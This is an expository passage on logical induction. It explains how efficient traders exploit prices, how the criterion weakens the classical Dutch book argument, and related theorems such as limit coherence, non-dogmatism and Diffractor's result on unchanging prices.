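Write *T<sub>i</sub>* for everything the trader bought, sold, paid and received on day *i*, and *W*(…) for its value in world *W*, where a ticket is worth $1 if its sentence is true in *W* and nothing if it is false. The trader's *plausible net worths* are the numbers in the set

{ *W*(*T*<sub>1</sub> + *T*<sub>2</sub> + … + *T<sub>n</sub>*) : *n* is any day, and *W* is any world plausible on day *n* }.

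The trader *exploits* the prices if this set is bounded below but not above. This means that the trader's losses never exceed some fixed sum, such as $100, in any plausible world on any day. But for any sum, however large, its gains exceed that sum in some plausible world on some day. A market meets the *logical induction criterion*, and is a *logical inductor*, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

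Suppose the reasoner prices "1+1=2" at $0.50 every day, a trader buys one ticket on it every day, and the deductive process publishes the sentence on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, and in some plausible worlds its nine tickets are worthless. Its net worth never goes lower than that. On day 10 those worlds are ruled out, and its ten tickets, which cost $5, are worth $10 in every remaining world. It gains another $0.50 every day after that, so by day 1,000 it is $500 ahead. The trader exploits the reasoner's prices because its losses never exceed $4.50 and its gains grow without limit.

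If the trader had bought the same tickets on a sentence that the process never proves or refutes, there would always be some plausible worlds in which it was false. After 1,000 days the trader's net worth would be $500 in some plausible worlds and −$500 in others, and the gap would keep widening. The set of possible net worths would have no lower bound, so this trader would not exploit a reasoner who priced the sentence at $0.50 forever.

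The lower bound also disqualifies traders who win by raising their stakes. Garrabrant and colleagues consider one that buys 10 tickets when the price is low, sells them when it is high, and then repeats this with 100 tickets, 1,000 and so on. If the price swings between $0.40 and $0.60, the trader makes $2, then $20, then $200. But it has to spend $400 on the third batch after winning only $22, and each later batch puts about ten times as much at risk as the one before. A trader who always bought a single ticket at $0.40 and sold it at $0.60 would make only $0.20 per swing but would never be down more than $0.40. That trader does exploit the prices, so the prices of a logical inductor cannot swing like this for ever.

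The one-line version of the criterion is misleading about the upper bound. A trader can exploit the prices without being sure of a profit or ever receiving one, because its gains need to appear in only one plausible world per day. Suppose the price of a sentence starts at $0.50 and halves every day, and the deductive process never proves or refutes the sentence. A trader who buys one ticket a day will spend less than $1 in total, so it is never more than $1 down in any plausible world. After 1,000 days it holds 1,000 tickets and is more than $999 ahead in the worlds where the sentence is true. It therefore exploits the prices, even though the sentence is never proved.

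### Winning on tickets that never pay

In the paper's other example, the trader makes a certain gain on tickets that never pay out. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. Once the deductive process has published "φ or ψ", at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world. The trader then buys ten tickets on φ at $0.20 each and ten on ψ at $0.30 each, for a total of $5. The tickets are worth $10 if only one sentence is true and $20 if both are, so the trader gains $5 or $15. A trader who can do this every day gains at least $5 a day in every plausible world, and so exploits the prices.

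If tickets paid only on proof, this trader would lose its $5 every day, because nobody ever proves φ or ψ. Under that rule, the reasoner in the previous section could safely price a conjecture and its negation at 0.5 and 0.2. If plausible worlds determine the tickets' value instead, she can't safely keep those prices for ever, because a trader could buy both tickets for $0.70 every day and the pair would be worth $1 in every plausible world. This is one reason a logical inductor's limit prices obey additivity in full.

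Descriptions of logical induction often use payment on proof as a shorthand. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025), for instance, describes a prediction market that, "roughly speaking", pays off when a sentence is proven. Garrabrant and colleagues use the same picture, with a market maker who owes ticket holders $1 if and when the deductive process publishes the sentence. They call it "illustrative but incomplete" because of the example with φ and ψ. The picture fits the trader who bought "1+1=2". In the φ and ψ example, the trader's gain exists only in the valuation of its tickets, and the trader can turn that gain into cash only if the reasoner later raises her prices and it sells the tickets back to her.

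### The two tests side by side

The same five parts make up both tests.

| Part | Classical Dutch book argument | Logical induction criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | One list of credences that the reasoner holds at one time | A new list every day, without end, from a single program |
| Bettors | Anyone, with unlimited time to think | Programs that write each day's order in polynomial time, in amounts that vary continuously with the prices |
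| Settlement | All logically possible assignments of true and false | All assignments that respect "and", "or", "not" and the proofs published so far |
| What counts as a loss | Bets that together lose her money in every possible case | Trades whose plausible net worth has a lower bound but no upper bound |
| Bridge premise | A reasoner who is open to such a loss is irrational | A reasoner with limited powers of deduction is irrational if an efficient trader can exploit her |

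A bettor with limited computing time can still know things that the reasoner doesn't. A program can have any finite number of facts written into its code, so some efficient trader has the 87,653rd digit of π built in. Suppose the digit is 7, the reasoner prices this claim at 0.1, and the deductive process takes 1,000 days to prove it. The trader buys a ticket every day and is $900 ahead when the proof appears. If the reasoner then raises her price to 1, the trader makes nothing more, so it has not exploited her.

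An efficient trader cannot have infinitely many hard-to-compute facts built in. For example, the claim on each day *n* might be that the digit of π in position 2<sup>*n*</sup> is a 7. A trader who could compute these digits in time to trade could profit every day against a price of 0.1. But no known method finds them in time polynomial in *n*, and if no efficient method can predict them at all, a logical inductor learns to price these claims at 0.1.

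This partly answers Eells's objection to Hacking, because the criterion fixes the class of traders in advance, so a reasoner does not get weaker opponents by thinking less. It also makes difficulty the standard, as Eells wanted, since a pattern counts against her only if a program can find it in polynomial time. But the criterion drops the classical assumption that bettors can out-think the reasoner. She may take as long as she likes, and in the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, she does far more computing each day than any one trader.

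The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three versions of the axiom that certain truths have probability 1, covering only the truths of propositional logic, all logical truths, or all necessary truths. The classical argument requires choosing one before the betting starts. The logical induction criterion starts with the propositional version and adds the rest as the deductive process publishes it. Even the rules for "every" and "some" can't rule out any worlds until they appear among the published theorems. If the process eventually publishes enough to determine Peano arithmetic, every world that conflicts with arithmetic is ruled out at some point, but some such worlds remain on any given day.

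A trade's risk still counts after a proof settles the trade, because the set of plausible net worths includes those from every day so far. A trader that buys a million tickets on a theorem at $0.50 before the proof appears keeps a plausible net worth of −$500,000, even though the bet was bound to win. This matters most to a trader that can generate a series of theorems with ever longer proofs. If it buys a ticket on each one as it comes, the unproved tickets pile up and its plausible losses have no limit. It can still exploit low prices by buying one ticket and waiting for the proof before it buys the next. Garrabrant and colleagues use a more careful version of this trader, which never has more than one ticket's worth of unsettled bets.

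Under the classical Dutch book argument, a reasoner is irrational if she can be made to lose even a cent for certain. Suppose she prices a sentence and its negation at 0.6 each. A trader who sells her both tickets every day makes $0.20 a day, and there is no plausible world in which it loses. If she keeps these prices forever, the trader exploits her and she fails the logical induction criterion. If she corrects them after 100 days, she has lost $20 to this trader but can still be a logical inductor, and the same would be true if she had lost a million dollars.

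Similarly, many economists accept that a stock market sometimes misprices shares but believe that no strategy can reliably beat it using the information available, a claim they call the *efficient market hypothesis*. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* describes the main result about logical inductors as a specific and precise formulation of that hypothesis.

Anyone with enough logic can tell from a single list of prices whether it allows a Dutch book. Exploitation under the logical induction criterion requires gains that grow without limit over an endless run of days, so no record up to today, however bad, can prove that a reasoner fails the criterion.

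Garrabrant and colleagues call their criterion a weakening of the "no Dutch book" criterion. They say, roughly, that a rational reasoner with limited powers of deduction should have beliefs that no efficiently constructed Dutch book strategy can exploit. They support this partly by analogy with the classical argument and partly by the number of good properties that follow from the criterion. They listed seventeen properties that philosophers and computer scientists have wanted in a reasoner who is uncertain about logic. They designed their algorithm to have only two of these, being computable and being hard to exploit, and then proved that it has ten more. They do not offer a separate argument that a reasoner who fails the test is irrational.

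### A reasoner who passes

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any deductive process, there is a computable market that no efficient trader exploits. The criterion needs this existence theorem as a counterpart to the converse Dutch book theorem. If efficient traders could exploit every computable market, failing the test would not count against a reasoner.

Both theorems identify safe prices. De Finetti's theorem and its converse describe all of them, while the existence theorem provides one market that is safe against limited bettors and does not describe the others. That market can be computed even for arithmetic, where no program can compute coherent prices.

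The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with one ticket and one trader. The trader must commit to an order at every possible price before the reasoner sets one. If it would buy even at $1, she sets the price at $1, and it can't gain because the ticket never pays more. If it would sell even at $0, she sets the price at $0, and it can't gain because the ticket never pays less. Otherwise it buys at $0 and sells at $1, and since its order varies continuously with the price, there is a price in between at which it does neither. *Defensive forecasting* has a similar result for a game in which a sceptic bets against a forecaster's probabilities. If the sceptic's stake varies continuously with the forecast, the forecaster can ensure that the sceptic's capital never grows, whatever happens.

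The full construction pools all the efficient traders into one. The algorithm lists them by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and ignoring late orders. On day *n* it takes the first *n* traders and makes a copy of each for every whole-dollar budget, cutting back any order that could overspend the budget in a plausible world. It multiplies the orders of trader *k* with budget *b* by 2<sup>−*k*−*b*</sup> and adds them up. It then needs prices at which the pool has nothing to gain. Consider an adjustment that raises the price of whatever the pool would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell. Brouwer's fixed point theorem says that a continuous map from a box to itself leaves some point where it is, so there are prices that this adjustment doesn't change. At those prices the pool buys only at $1 and sells only at $0. These prices may not be fractions, so the algorithm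 searches for fractions close enough that the pool gains at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup> dollars in any world. Over all the days, the pool therefore gains less than $1. The scaled-down budgets add up to $2, so if any one trader exploited the prices, the pool would gain at least a fixed share of that trader's winnings minus $2, which would grow without limit. Since the pool's gains stay below $1, no efficient trader exploits the prices.

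The pool is a slow program, and the search for prices is slower still, because it tries one price list after another until it finds one that works. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm is not meant for practical use. It also changes the classical order of play, in which de Finetti's bettor sees the reasoner's prices and then chooses his bets. The traders' formulas depend on the prices too, but the reasoner reads those formulas before she sets the prices.

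This way of pooling bettors also works outside logic. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) adapts it to predicting sequences, calling the market a "forecaster" and the trader a "gambler". It proves that for any countable collection of gamblers, there is a forecaster against whom none of them can turn a finite budget into an infinite profit. The polynomial-time traders are one such collection.

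The proof would fail if traders could react abruptly to prices. Let χ be the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents", which logicians can construct with the technique Gödel used for sentences about their own provability. If the price of χ is $0.49, χ is true, and the $0.49 ticket is worth $1. If the price is $0.50, χ is false, and the reasoner will pay $0.50 for a worthless ticket. A trader who bought one ticket at any price below $0.50 and sold one at any other price would profit whatever price the reasoner set. The definition excludes this trader because its order jumps from buying to selling at $0.50. An allowed trader could buy one ticket at $0.49, buy less and less as the price rises towards $0.50, and sell one at $0.51, but it would trade nothing at $0.50, so the reasoner can choose that price. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret this restriction to mean that traders can see prices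 only to a finite precision. They show that if there is a sentence like χ for each day, a logical inductor's price on each day for that day's sentence approaches $0.50 over time.

The reasoner can also deal with abrupt bettors by choosing her price at random. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, compares the two approaches for the forecasting game. A forecaster who faces continuous bettors can make definite forecasts, while one who faces arbitrary bettors must be able to randomise. Vovk shows that the second result follows from the first by smoothing the bettor's moves until they are continuous. For χ, the reasoner could pick a price at random from a narrow range around $0.50, so that a trader who has to commit beforehand cannot tell which side of $0.50 it will fall on.

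## Which coherence properties return, and which coherent prices fail

A logical inductor can lose to any single Dutch book and still meet the criterion, because one book costs it a fixed sum. If it leaves the same book open forever, a trader can collect every day and win without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues use this to show that much of classical coherence follows from their criterion, though most of it holds only eventually or in a weaker form.

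### The same ten cents every day

A logical inductor's price for any sentence φ converges to a *limit price*, written P∞(φ), because a trader could profit forever from a price that kept swinging.

The continuum hypothesis says that no infinite size lies between the number of whole numbers and the number of points on a line. A rival claim says that exactly one does. The two can't both be true, and the usual axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, settle neither. Suppose a reasoner's limit prices are 0.3 for each claim and 0.5 for "one or the other". Additivity requires the last price to be 0.6, which is 0.1 higher.

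Her prices on a particular day may still be some way from these limits, but from some day on, the two separate prices together exceed the combined price by at least $0.09. By some day the deductive process will also have produced enough to show that the claims exclude each other. Let *s* be the later of the two days. A trader does nothing until day *s*. Every day after that, it sells her a ticket on each claim and buys the combined ticket from her, as in the book on the Reds and the Blues. Each day it takes in at least $0.09 more than it spends, and the payments on the three tickets cancel in every plausible world, so after a thousand days it is at least $90 ahead. It has risked nothing, because it held no tickets while both claims were true in some plausible world.

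In general, if the limit prices break additivity by more than ε, there is a trader whose net worth on day *n* is at least ε(*n* − *s*) in every plausible world, where *s* is a constant written into the trader's program. We may be unable to work out *s*, but the proof requires only that a trader with the right value exists.

This argument is one part of the theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call *Limit Coherence*. Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that prices are coherent with a set of axioms if they meet three conditions, and the proof supplies a trader for each way of breaking one:

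- Every theorem must have a limit price of 1. If a theorem's limit price were $0.90, a trader could wait for the deductive process to publish it and then buy a ticket a day, gaining about $0.10 each time.
- Every refutable sentence must have a limit price of 0. If the limit price were $0.10, a trader could wait for the refutation and then sell her a worthless ticket every day for about $0.10.
- When the axioms prove that two sentences cannot both be true, the limit price of "one or the other" must be the sum of the two limit prices. If the combined ticket is too cheap, the trader above exploits the prices. If it is too expensive, a trader that reverses every order does.

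The limit prices therefore form a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the axioms, meaning the worlds that no proof will rule out. If the axioms prove or disprove a sentence, its price converges to 1 or 0. Only sentences the axioms leave open, like the two claims about infinite sizes, can have limit prices in between.

No program can compute coherent prices for arithmetic, but a logical inductor is a program whose prices approach them. That alone is a modest achievement, since Abram Demski had published an algorithm with the same property in 2012, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge. Coherence in the limit also doesn't constrain a reasoner's earlier prices. She could give credence 1 to both "this program prints 0 on input 7" and "this program prints 1 on input 7" until the program finished, then correct herself.

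### Ahead of the proofs

Garrabrant and colleagues use a very slow program, *prg*, to illustrate what the criterion requires before the limit. The program takes a whole number and always prints 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms cannot prove that it always does. For any particular number *n*, the claim "*prg* prints 0, 1 or 2 on input *n*" has a proof, because one can run the program and write down each step. The run may take far longer than *n* days, but writing down the claim takes almost no time.

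A sequence of sentences is *efficiently computable* if some program can write its *n*th sentence within the time limit that applies to traders. *Provability Induction* is the theorem that, for every efficiently computable sequence of theorems, the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* tends to 1. If the sentences are all refutable, the price tends to 0. So for large enough *n*, the reasoner must be almost sure by day *n* that *prg* will print 0, 1 or 2 on input *n*. If the deductive process takes 10<sup>*n*</sup> days to confirm this, her lead over it grows with *n*.

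The proof uses the trader from the previous section that holds one unproved ticket at a time. If the day's claim cost less than $0.95 on infinitely many days, this trader would gain at least $0.05 on each ticket and exploit her, however long it had to wait between purchases.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, and the program that writes the sequence to Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proving them. Once Hardy had verified enough of these results, he had reason to trust the next one before he could prove it. The theorem doesn't specify how many verifications are enough.

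Comparing the *n*th sentence with the *n*th day is somewhat arbitrary, but the result doesn't depend much on that choice. The odd-numbered and even-numbered sentences of an efficiently computable sequence form two more such sequences, so the reasoner must also learn to keep up with two claims a day, and by the same reasoning with any number that grows like a fixed power of *n*. She also doesn't go back on what she has learned. By another theorem, *Persistence of Knowledge*, the lowest price she puts on the *n*th sentence in a sequence of theorems, on day *n* or at any later time, tends to 1.

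### Constraints without answers

The claim about *prg* can be split into three: "it prints 0 on input *n*", "it prints 1" and "it prints 2". None of these gives a sequence of theorems, and the reasoner may have no way to know which is true until the run ends, but she can know that exactly one is. By the theorem on *exclusive and exhaustive* sentences, if the axioms prove, for every *n*, that exactly one of *k* sentences is true, then the sum of her day-*n* prices for those sentences must tend to 1. The sequences must again be efficiently computable.

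Suppose that on some day her prices for the three outputs are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. A trader sells her one ticket on each for a total of $1.20. The deductive process has not yet shown that the outputs exclude each other, so all three claims are true in some plausible worlds. In those worlds the trader owes $3 and loses $1.80. To limit this possible loss, it sells only one set and waits. When the process publishes the result of the run, the trader owes exactly $1 and has made $0.20. It can then repeat the trade on the next day when the prices add up to at least 1.10. If there are infinitely many such days, it exploits her.

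This is a delayed Dutch book. The classical argument excludes from the start any world in which all three claims are true, but here the trader bears a bounded risk until the deductive process rules those worlds out.

The theorem applies to the reasoner who passed Garber's test while pricing each of the ten possible values of a digit of π at 0.9. She can do this for one digit on one day and still be a logical inductor. But if she does it every day, for the digit in position 2<sup>*n*</sup> on day *n*, a trader will exploit her by repeatedly selling her contracts on all ten values, one set at a time.

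*Affine Coherence* extends the result from sums of 1 to every linear relation between truth values. Let *A<sub>n</sub>* be a bundle for day *n*, made up of some cash and some tickets, where a negative number of tickets means a sale. An efficient program writes the bundles, which may vary continuously with the prices, and their total size never exceeds some fixed bound. Each bundle has a worth in every world consistent with the axioms, a value P∞(*A<sub>n</sub>*) at the limit prices, and a value P<sub>*n*</sub>(*A<sub>n</sub>*) at the prices on day *n*. Half of the theorem says that

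lim inf (lowest worth of *A<sub>n</sub>* in any consistent world) ≤ lim inf P∞(*A<sub>n</sub>*) ≤ lim inf P<sub>*n*</sub>(*A<sub>n</sub>*).

The *lim inf* of a sequence is the highest level it stays above in the long run, apart from dips that shrink to nothing. The other half is the same, but with highest worths and upper levels. So if every consistent world values the bundles between $2 and $3, her prices for them on the day must also end up between $2 and $3, with an error that shrinks to zero.

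By de Finetti's theorem, prices for a finite list of sentences allow no Dutch book exactly when the price of every bundle lies between the least and the most that the bundle could pay. If a bundle cost more than it could ever pay, the bettor would sell it to the person who set the prices, and if it cost less than it was sure to pay, he would buy it. Affine Coherence imposes the same condition on the *n*th bundle on day *n*, up to an error that tends to zero.

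The consistent worlds in the theorem are those not ruled out by any proof the deductive process will ever publish. If *prg* prints 0 on every input for which a second program, *helper*, reports an error, the reasoner must learn to price "*prg* prints 0 on input *n*" at least as high as "*helper* reports an error on input *n*", even if running either program would take her years. If exactly three claims in each of a series of groups of seven are true, and it is hard to tell which, she must learn to price each group at a total of 3. The theorem also covers the three-way conflict between "1 or 2", "2 or 3" and "1 or 3", which relative coherence does not cover, as long as such conflicts come up in an efficiently computable series. At most two of the three claims can be true, so she must learn to price them at a total of no more than 2.

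Coherence with the axioms requires a reasoner to know the outputs of *prg* as well as respect the relations between them. The logical induction criterion requires only that she respect the relations. Her prices must fit the fact that three of the seven claims are true, but she may be unsure which three until she finds out. For a reasoner who cannot work out every consequence of what she knows, this is the main gain over the classical argument.

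### Sequences, not single sentences

All three theorems concern efficiently computable sequences. For each sequence and each margin of error, there is a day after which her price for the *n*th sentence on day *n* is always within that margin of the value the theorem gives. That day depends on the sequence, and the theorems put no limit on how late it comes, so they guarantee nothing about her price for a particular sentence on a particular day.

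A sentence such as "*prg* prints 2 on input 32" belongs to many sequences at once. One consists of the claims that *prg* prints 2 on input 1, on input 2 and so on, and another of the claims that *prg* prints 1 on input 32, 2 on input 32 and so on. Each sequence eventually constrains her prices, but none of them has to do so by day 32. On any day there are other sequences whose pattern she has not yet learned.

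The requirement that the sequence be efficiently computable also keeps Provability Induction from implying logical omniscience. Consider a list that gives the true digit of π in position 2<sup>*n*</sup> for each *n*, beginning with "the digit in position 2 is a 4". Every sentence on the list is a theorem, so if Provability Induction applied to it, the reasoner would have to be nearly certain of the *n*th digit on the list by day *n*. But no known program can write this list efficiently, and if no efficient program can even predict the digits, her price for the true value can stay near 0.1. An efficient program can still list the ten possible answers for each position, so her prices for them must approach a sum of 1 as *n* grows.

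### Coins that nobody tosses

Some prices obey the probability axioms every day and still fail the logical induction criterion. The example below is not in the paper by Garrabrant and colleagues, but it can be derived directly from their definitions.

Suppose a language's only basic sentences are c<sub>1</sub>, c<sub>2</sub>, c<sub>3</sub> and so on without end, and the deductive process outputs only truths of propositional logic. Every assignment of true and false to the basic sentences then remains plausible forever. A reasoner treats these sentences as independent tosses of a fair coin. She prices any sentence containing *n* of them at the fraction of their 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible truth assignments that make it true. A program can compute these prices, which are coherent from the first day and never change.

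On day *n*, a trader buys one ticket on "c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub> and … and c<sub>*n*</sub>". The ticket costs 2<sup>−*n*</sup> dollars.

| Day | Price of the day's ticket | Total spent so far | Net worth if every c is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 2 | $0.25 | $0.75 | $1.25 |
| 3 | $0.125 | $0.875 | $2.125 |
| 10 | about $0.001 | about $0.999 | about $9.00 |
| 1,000 | almost nothing | just under $1 | just over $999 |

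The trader never spends more than $1 in total, so its net worth never falls below −$1 in any world. In the world where every c is true, all its tickets win, and its net worth on day *n* is more than *n* − 1 dollars. Its orders take very little time to write and don't depend on the prices, so it satisfies every condition on traders. It therefore exploits her, so she is not a logical inductor.

This is not a Dutch book. If c<sub>1</sub> is false, which she gives probability one half, all the tickets are worthless and she gains whatever the trader has spent. If the first three are true and the fourth is false, the trader ends about $2 ahead and stays there. The trader's winnings grow without limit only if every c is true, which has probability 0 by her own prices. Her expected gain under her own probabilities is exactly zero on every day, as it should be for fair bets.

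She fails the test because the definition of exploitation assigns no weights to plausible worlds. The trader in the previous section profited from a single undecided sentence whose price kept halving. In the coin example no price ever changes, and the trader gets ever cheaper tickets by moving to a longer sentence each day.

The result also depends on the coins never being tossed. If the deductive process published the results of real tosses one by one, a tail would eventually appear with probability one. The first tail would rule out the world in which every c is true, and the trader's gains would stop there. Because the sentences are never settled, that world remains plausible.

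### What a logical inductor must leave open

Two theorems constrain which coherent prices a logical inductor can end up with. By *Non-Dogmatism*, a sentence's limit price is below 1 if the axioms do not prove it, and above 0 if they do not refute it. The theorem applies only to limit prices. Its proof uses nearly the same trader as the halving example, except that this one buys another ticket only when the price has fallen far enough. Non-Dogmatism is a version for logic of *Cromwell's rule*, the statistician Dennis Lindley's name for the advice to keep credences of 0 and 1 for what is logically false or true.

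The claim that *prg* prints 0, 1 or 2 on every input has no proof, so its limit price must be below 1. The reasoner becomes almost certain of each instance in turn but never becomes certain of the generalisation. Limit prices are 1 for everything the axioms prove and for nothing else. If mathematical truths are necessary, they therefore violate the strongest version of the axiom on certain truths in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which requires credence 1 for every necessary truth.

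Non-Dogmatism is close to a condition that Abner Shimony proposed in 1955, now called *strict coherence*. Unlike ordinary coherence, it rules out weak Dutch books, in which the reasoner might lose and cannot gain. A logical inductor's limit prices are strictly coherent if the possible cases are the worlds consistent with the axioms. By Non-Dogmatism, the sentence that describes a losing case has a positive limit price, so the bets in a weak book would have a negative average value by the reasoner's own prices, and she would not regard them as fair.

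However, the reasoner in the coin example is also strictly coherent. Any sentence about *n* coins that could be true is true in at least one of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> outcomes, so its price is at least 2<sup>−*n*</sup>. She therefore gives positive credence to every possibility that a single sentence can express, but she still fails the criterion.

She fails because her prices violate *Uniform Non-Dogmatism*. This property says that if a program, however slow, can list an endless series of sentences that are jointly consistent with the axioms, their limit prices all stay above some fixed positive number. The sentences "c<sub>1</sub>", "c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub>", "c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub> and c<sub>3</sub>" and so on form such a series, but in the coin example their prices fall towards 0. So no logical inductor can end up treating the c's as independent fair coins, which is surprising,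 since the axioms don't imply that they are anything else.

Suppose the reasoner instead gives probability 0.01 to the hypothesis that every c is true and 0.99 to the hypothesis that they are independent fair coins. The conjunction of the first *n* never costs less than $0.01, so the trader's purchases now cost almost $11 over the first thousand days and more than $1,000 over the first hundred thousand. The trader would lose all of that if c<sub>1</sub> is false, so its risk has no limit and it no longer exploits the reasoner.

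The change also lets her learn. Given that the first ten are true, her credence that the eleventh is true is the price of all eleven together divided by the price of the first ten, which is about 0.96. The reasoner who believed only in fair coins would have said 0.5, even after a million heads. Garrabrant and colleagues (2017) describe non-dogmatism as an inductive property for this reason. A reasoner whose prices leave every consistent possibility open can later suppose that one of them holds and still have coherent beliefs.

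The mixed prices also fail, against a different trader. The conjunction "not c<sub>1</sub> and not c<sub>2</sub> and … and not c<sub>*n*</sub>" costs 0.99 × 2<sup>−*n*</sup> dollars, so a trader who bets on unbroken tails by buying one share for each *n* spends less than $1 in total and exploits her. She could reserve another 0.01 for that pattern, but the same problem would arise with the alternating pattern and with the pattern that is true only at prime numbers. Uniform Non-Dogmatism requires limit prices that reserve a positive amount for every pattern that a program can generate.

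The share that a logical inductor reserves depends on how simple the pattern is. Garrabrant and colleagues prove *Occam bounds* for single sentences. There is a positive constant *C* such that every sentence the axioms do not refute has a limit price of at least *C* × 2<sup>−κ</sup>, where κ is the length of the shortest program that writes the sentence. For sequences like the c's, the limit prices give every finite string of results at least a fixed fraction of its weight under the *universal semimeasure*, Ray Solomonoff's uncomputable ideal predictor, which favours sequences with short programs.

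The same point applies to mathematical theories. A reasoner who starts with only the rules of logic and prices each of set theory's infinitely many axioms at 0.5, independently of the others, gives probability 0 to all of them holding together, and so rules out set theory in advance. If set theory is consistent, Uniform Non-Dogmatism implies that a logical inductor's limit prices give it positive probability. Solomonoff's universal semimeasure gives probability 0 to the complete and consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic, whereas a logical inductor's limit gives them positive probability.

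### Skipping to the end

The limit prices are coherent and strictly coherent, and they rule out no computable pattern. But a reasoner who used them from the first day would not be a logical inductor, as the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor showed in *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*.

Diffractor's proof applies to any prices that never change. It uses a tree of sentences, with each level dividing the possibilities more finely than the last. With the coins, the first level has the two possible results for c<sub>1</sub>, the second has the four possible results for c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub>, and the *m*th has 2<sup>*m*</sup>. Exactly one sentence on each level is true, so the prices on a level must add up to 1; otherwise a trader could exploit the gap with a daily book. At least one sentence on level *m* therefore costs no more than 2<sup>−*m*</sup> dollars.

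Each day the trader sells back whatever it bought the day before and spends $1 on the next sentence in the tree. Since the prices never change, it always gets its dollar back, so it never loses more than $1. When it reaches a sentence on the tenth level that costs 2<sup>−10</sup> dollars or less, its dollar buys at least 1,024 tickets, and it is at least $1,023 ahead in the worlds where that sentence is true. Cheaper sentences come later, so its best-case worth has no upper limit.

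Along the path that starts at the top of the tree and always follows the cheaper branch, the price at least halves at every step. This path describes a single world in which the trader's worth keeps reaching new highs forever.

The limit prices P∞ never change, so they are not a logical inductor. For arithmetic, P∞ also isn't computable, as a market must be by definition. Even without that requirement P∞ would fail, because Garrabrant and colleagues define exploitation for any sequence of prices, and by that definition an efficient trader exploits P∞. Uniform Non-Dogmatism doesn't prevent this, because it covers only patterns that a program can list. Diffractor points out that no program can list the pattern of the lucky world in the proof, since that world's prices would then have a positive lower bound.

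A working logical inductor is safe from this trader because its prices change. If the inductor lowers the price of a sentence after the trader has bought it, the trader sells at a loss, and its losses can grow without limit. Diffractor concludes that the criterion seems to restrict how prices and traders interact on the way to the limit, not the limit itself.

For arithmetic, Diffractor built the tree from statements about the consistency of stronger and stronger theories. Some of these statements imply others, so some branches describe no possible world, which doesn't happen with the coins. A commenter noted this problem and suggested using self-referential sentences instead.

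Diffractor takes the result as a sign that the criterion is too strong, and splits the criterion into two requirements. The first bans arbitrage, meaning gains in every possible world, and restores coherence. The second, which Diffractor calls Occamian, forbids the reasoner to underprice anything so severely that a trader could win without limit in some possible world. The coin example violates only the second requirement.

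Diffractor suggests two ways to weaken the criterion. One is to count a trader's winnings only if the worlds where they grow without limit have positive probability on some suitable measure. If the measure is the reasoner's own prices, the coin example passes, because she gives probability 0 to endless heads. If the measure favours simple patterns, the example still fails. Diffractor defends the proposal partly by arguing that the lucky world has no finite description, but "every c is true" is a very short description of it.

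The other suggestion is to require that the trader's worth tend to infinity in some world, not just that it have no upper limit, as in the present definition. This would disqualify Diffractor's own trader, whose worth in the lucky world is −$1 most of the time, with occasional spikes, but not the coin trader, whose worth rises every day in the world of endless heads. The same commenter argued that a similar trader defeats every set of unchanging prices even under the weaker definition. It spends 2<sup>−*n*</sup> dollars on the conjunction of *n* sentences, picks the sentences so that the conjunction costs no more than that, and sells and chooses again whenever the price turns out to be too high. The commenter offered this as a sketch and thought the remaining details, about continuity, were routine.

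## What the criterion allows on any given day

Every theorem in the previous section concerns either the limit prices or a logical inductor's prices after some unspecified day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices before that day can be almost anything.

### Ruining the 23rd day

If all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 are changed to 0, it gives no credence that day to "1+1=2", "1+1≠2" or anything else. The altered market is still a logical inductor, by the theorem *Closure under Finite Perturbations*. More generally, if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both meet the criterion or neither does.

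To see why, suppose a trader exploits the altered market. A programmer can adapt it to the original market, and the only complication is that its orders may depend on old prices. For instance, it might look up some sentence's price from day 23 every morning and buy that many tickets. The programmer therefore writes the altered prices for day 23 into the trader's formulas in place of the true ones. From day 24 on, the adapted trader places the same orders at the same prices as the first trader. Their net worths differ only because of trades up to day 23, and by no more than a fixed sum. If one net worth is bounded below but not above, so is the other. The adapted trader would then exploit the original market, which is impossible because that market is a logical inductor.

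The proof assumes that the programmer has to write in only finitely many old prices. This holds if each altered list has finitely many prices above 0, as in the market that Garrabrant and colleagues construct. Their definition of a market also allows lists with infinitely many, and then the theorem needs an extra condition. Suppose the list for day 23 gave a price of 1 to the true digit of π in position 2<sup>*n*</sup>, for every *n*, and 0 to the false ones. Traders could look up these digits on any later day. If the digits are as hard to predict as they seem, a trader could use the list to exploit later prices that no trader could have exploited without it.

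Garrabrant and colleagues use the theorem to explain why logical inductors break a natural extension of Cromwell's rule, under which a reasoner never gives credence 0 or 1 to a sentence that nobody has yet proved or refuted. A logical inductor can become certain, for example, that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the first four, as long as it corrects itself later. Non-Dogmatism rules out this mistake only for its limit prices.

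The mistakes can also be expensive. On day 23, when every price is 0, a trader can take tickets on "0=0 or 0≠0" for free. Each is worth $1 in every plausible world, so a trader who takes a million of them gains $1 million without risk. The reasoner can lose as much even if the trader may buy only one ticket a day. If she prices this sentence at 0 for the first million days before switching to the prices of a logical inductor, she loses $1 a day for a million days, and by the theorem she still meets the criterion.

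So for any sum *M*, some logical inductor loses *M* dollars to a trader who just buys one ticket a day on an obvious truth.

The criterion therefore rules out no prices over any finite number of days. If a reasoner uses any finite price list on each of those days and then continues with the prices of a logical inductor, the whole sequence is a logical inductor. Nor can a finite record, even a perfect one, prove that a reasoner meets the criterion. She could copy a logical inductor for a million days and then price every sentence at 0.5 for ever, and a trader who bought tickets on published theorems would exploit her.

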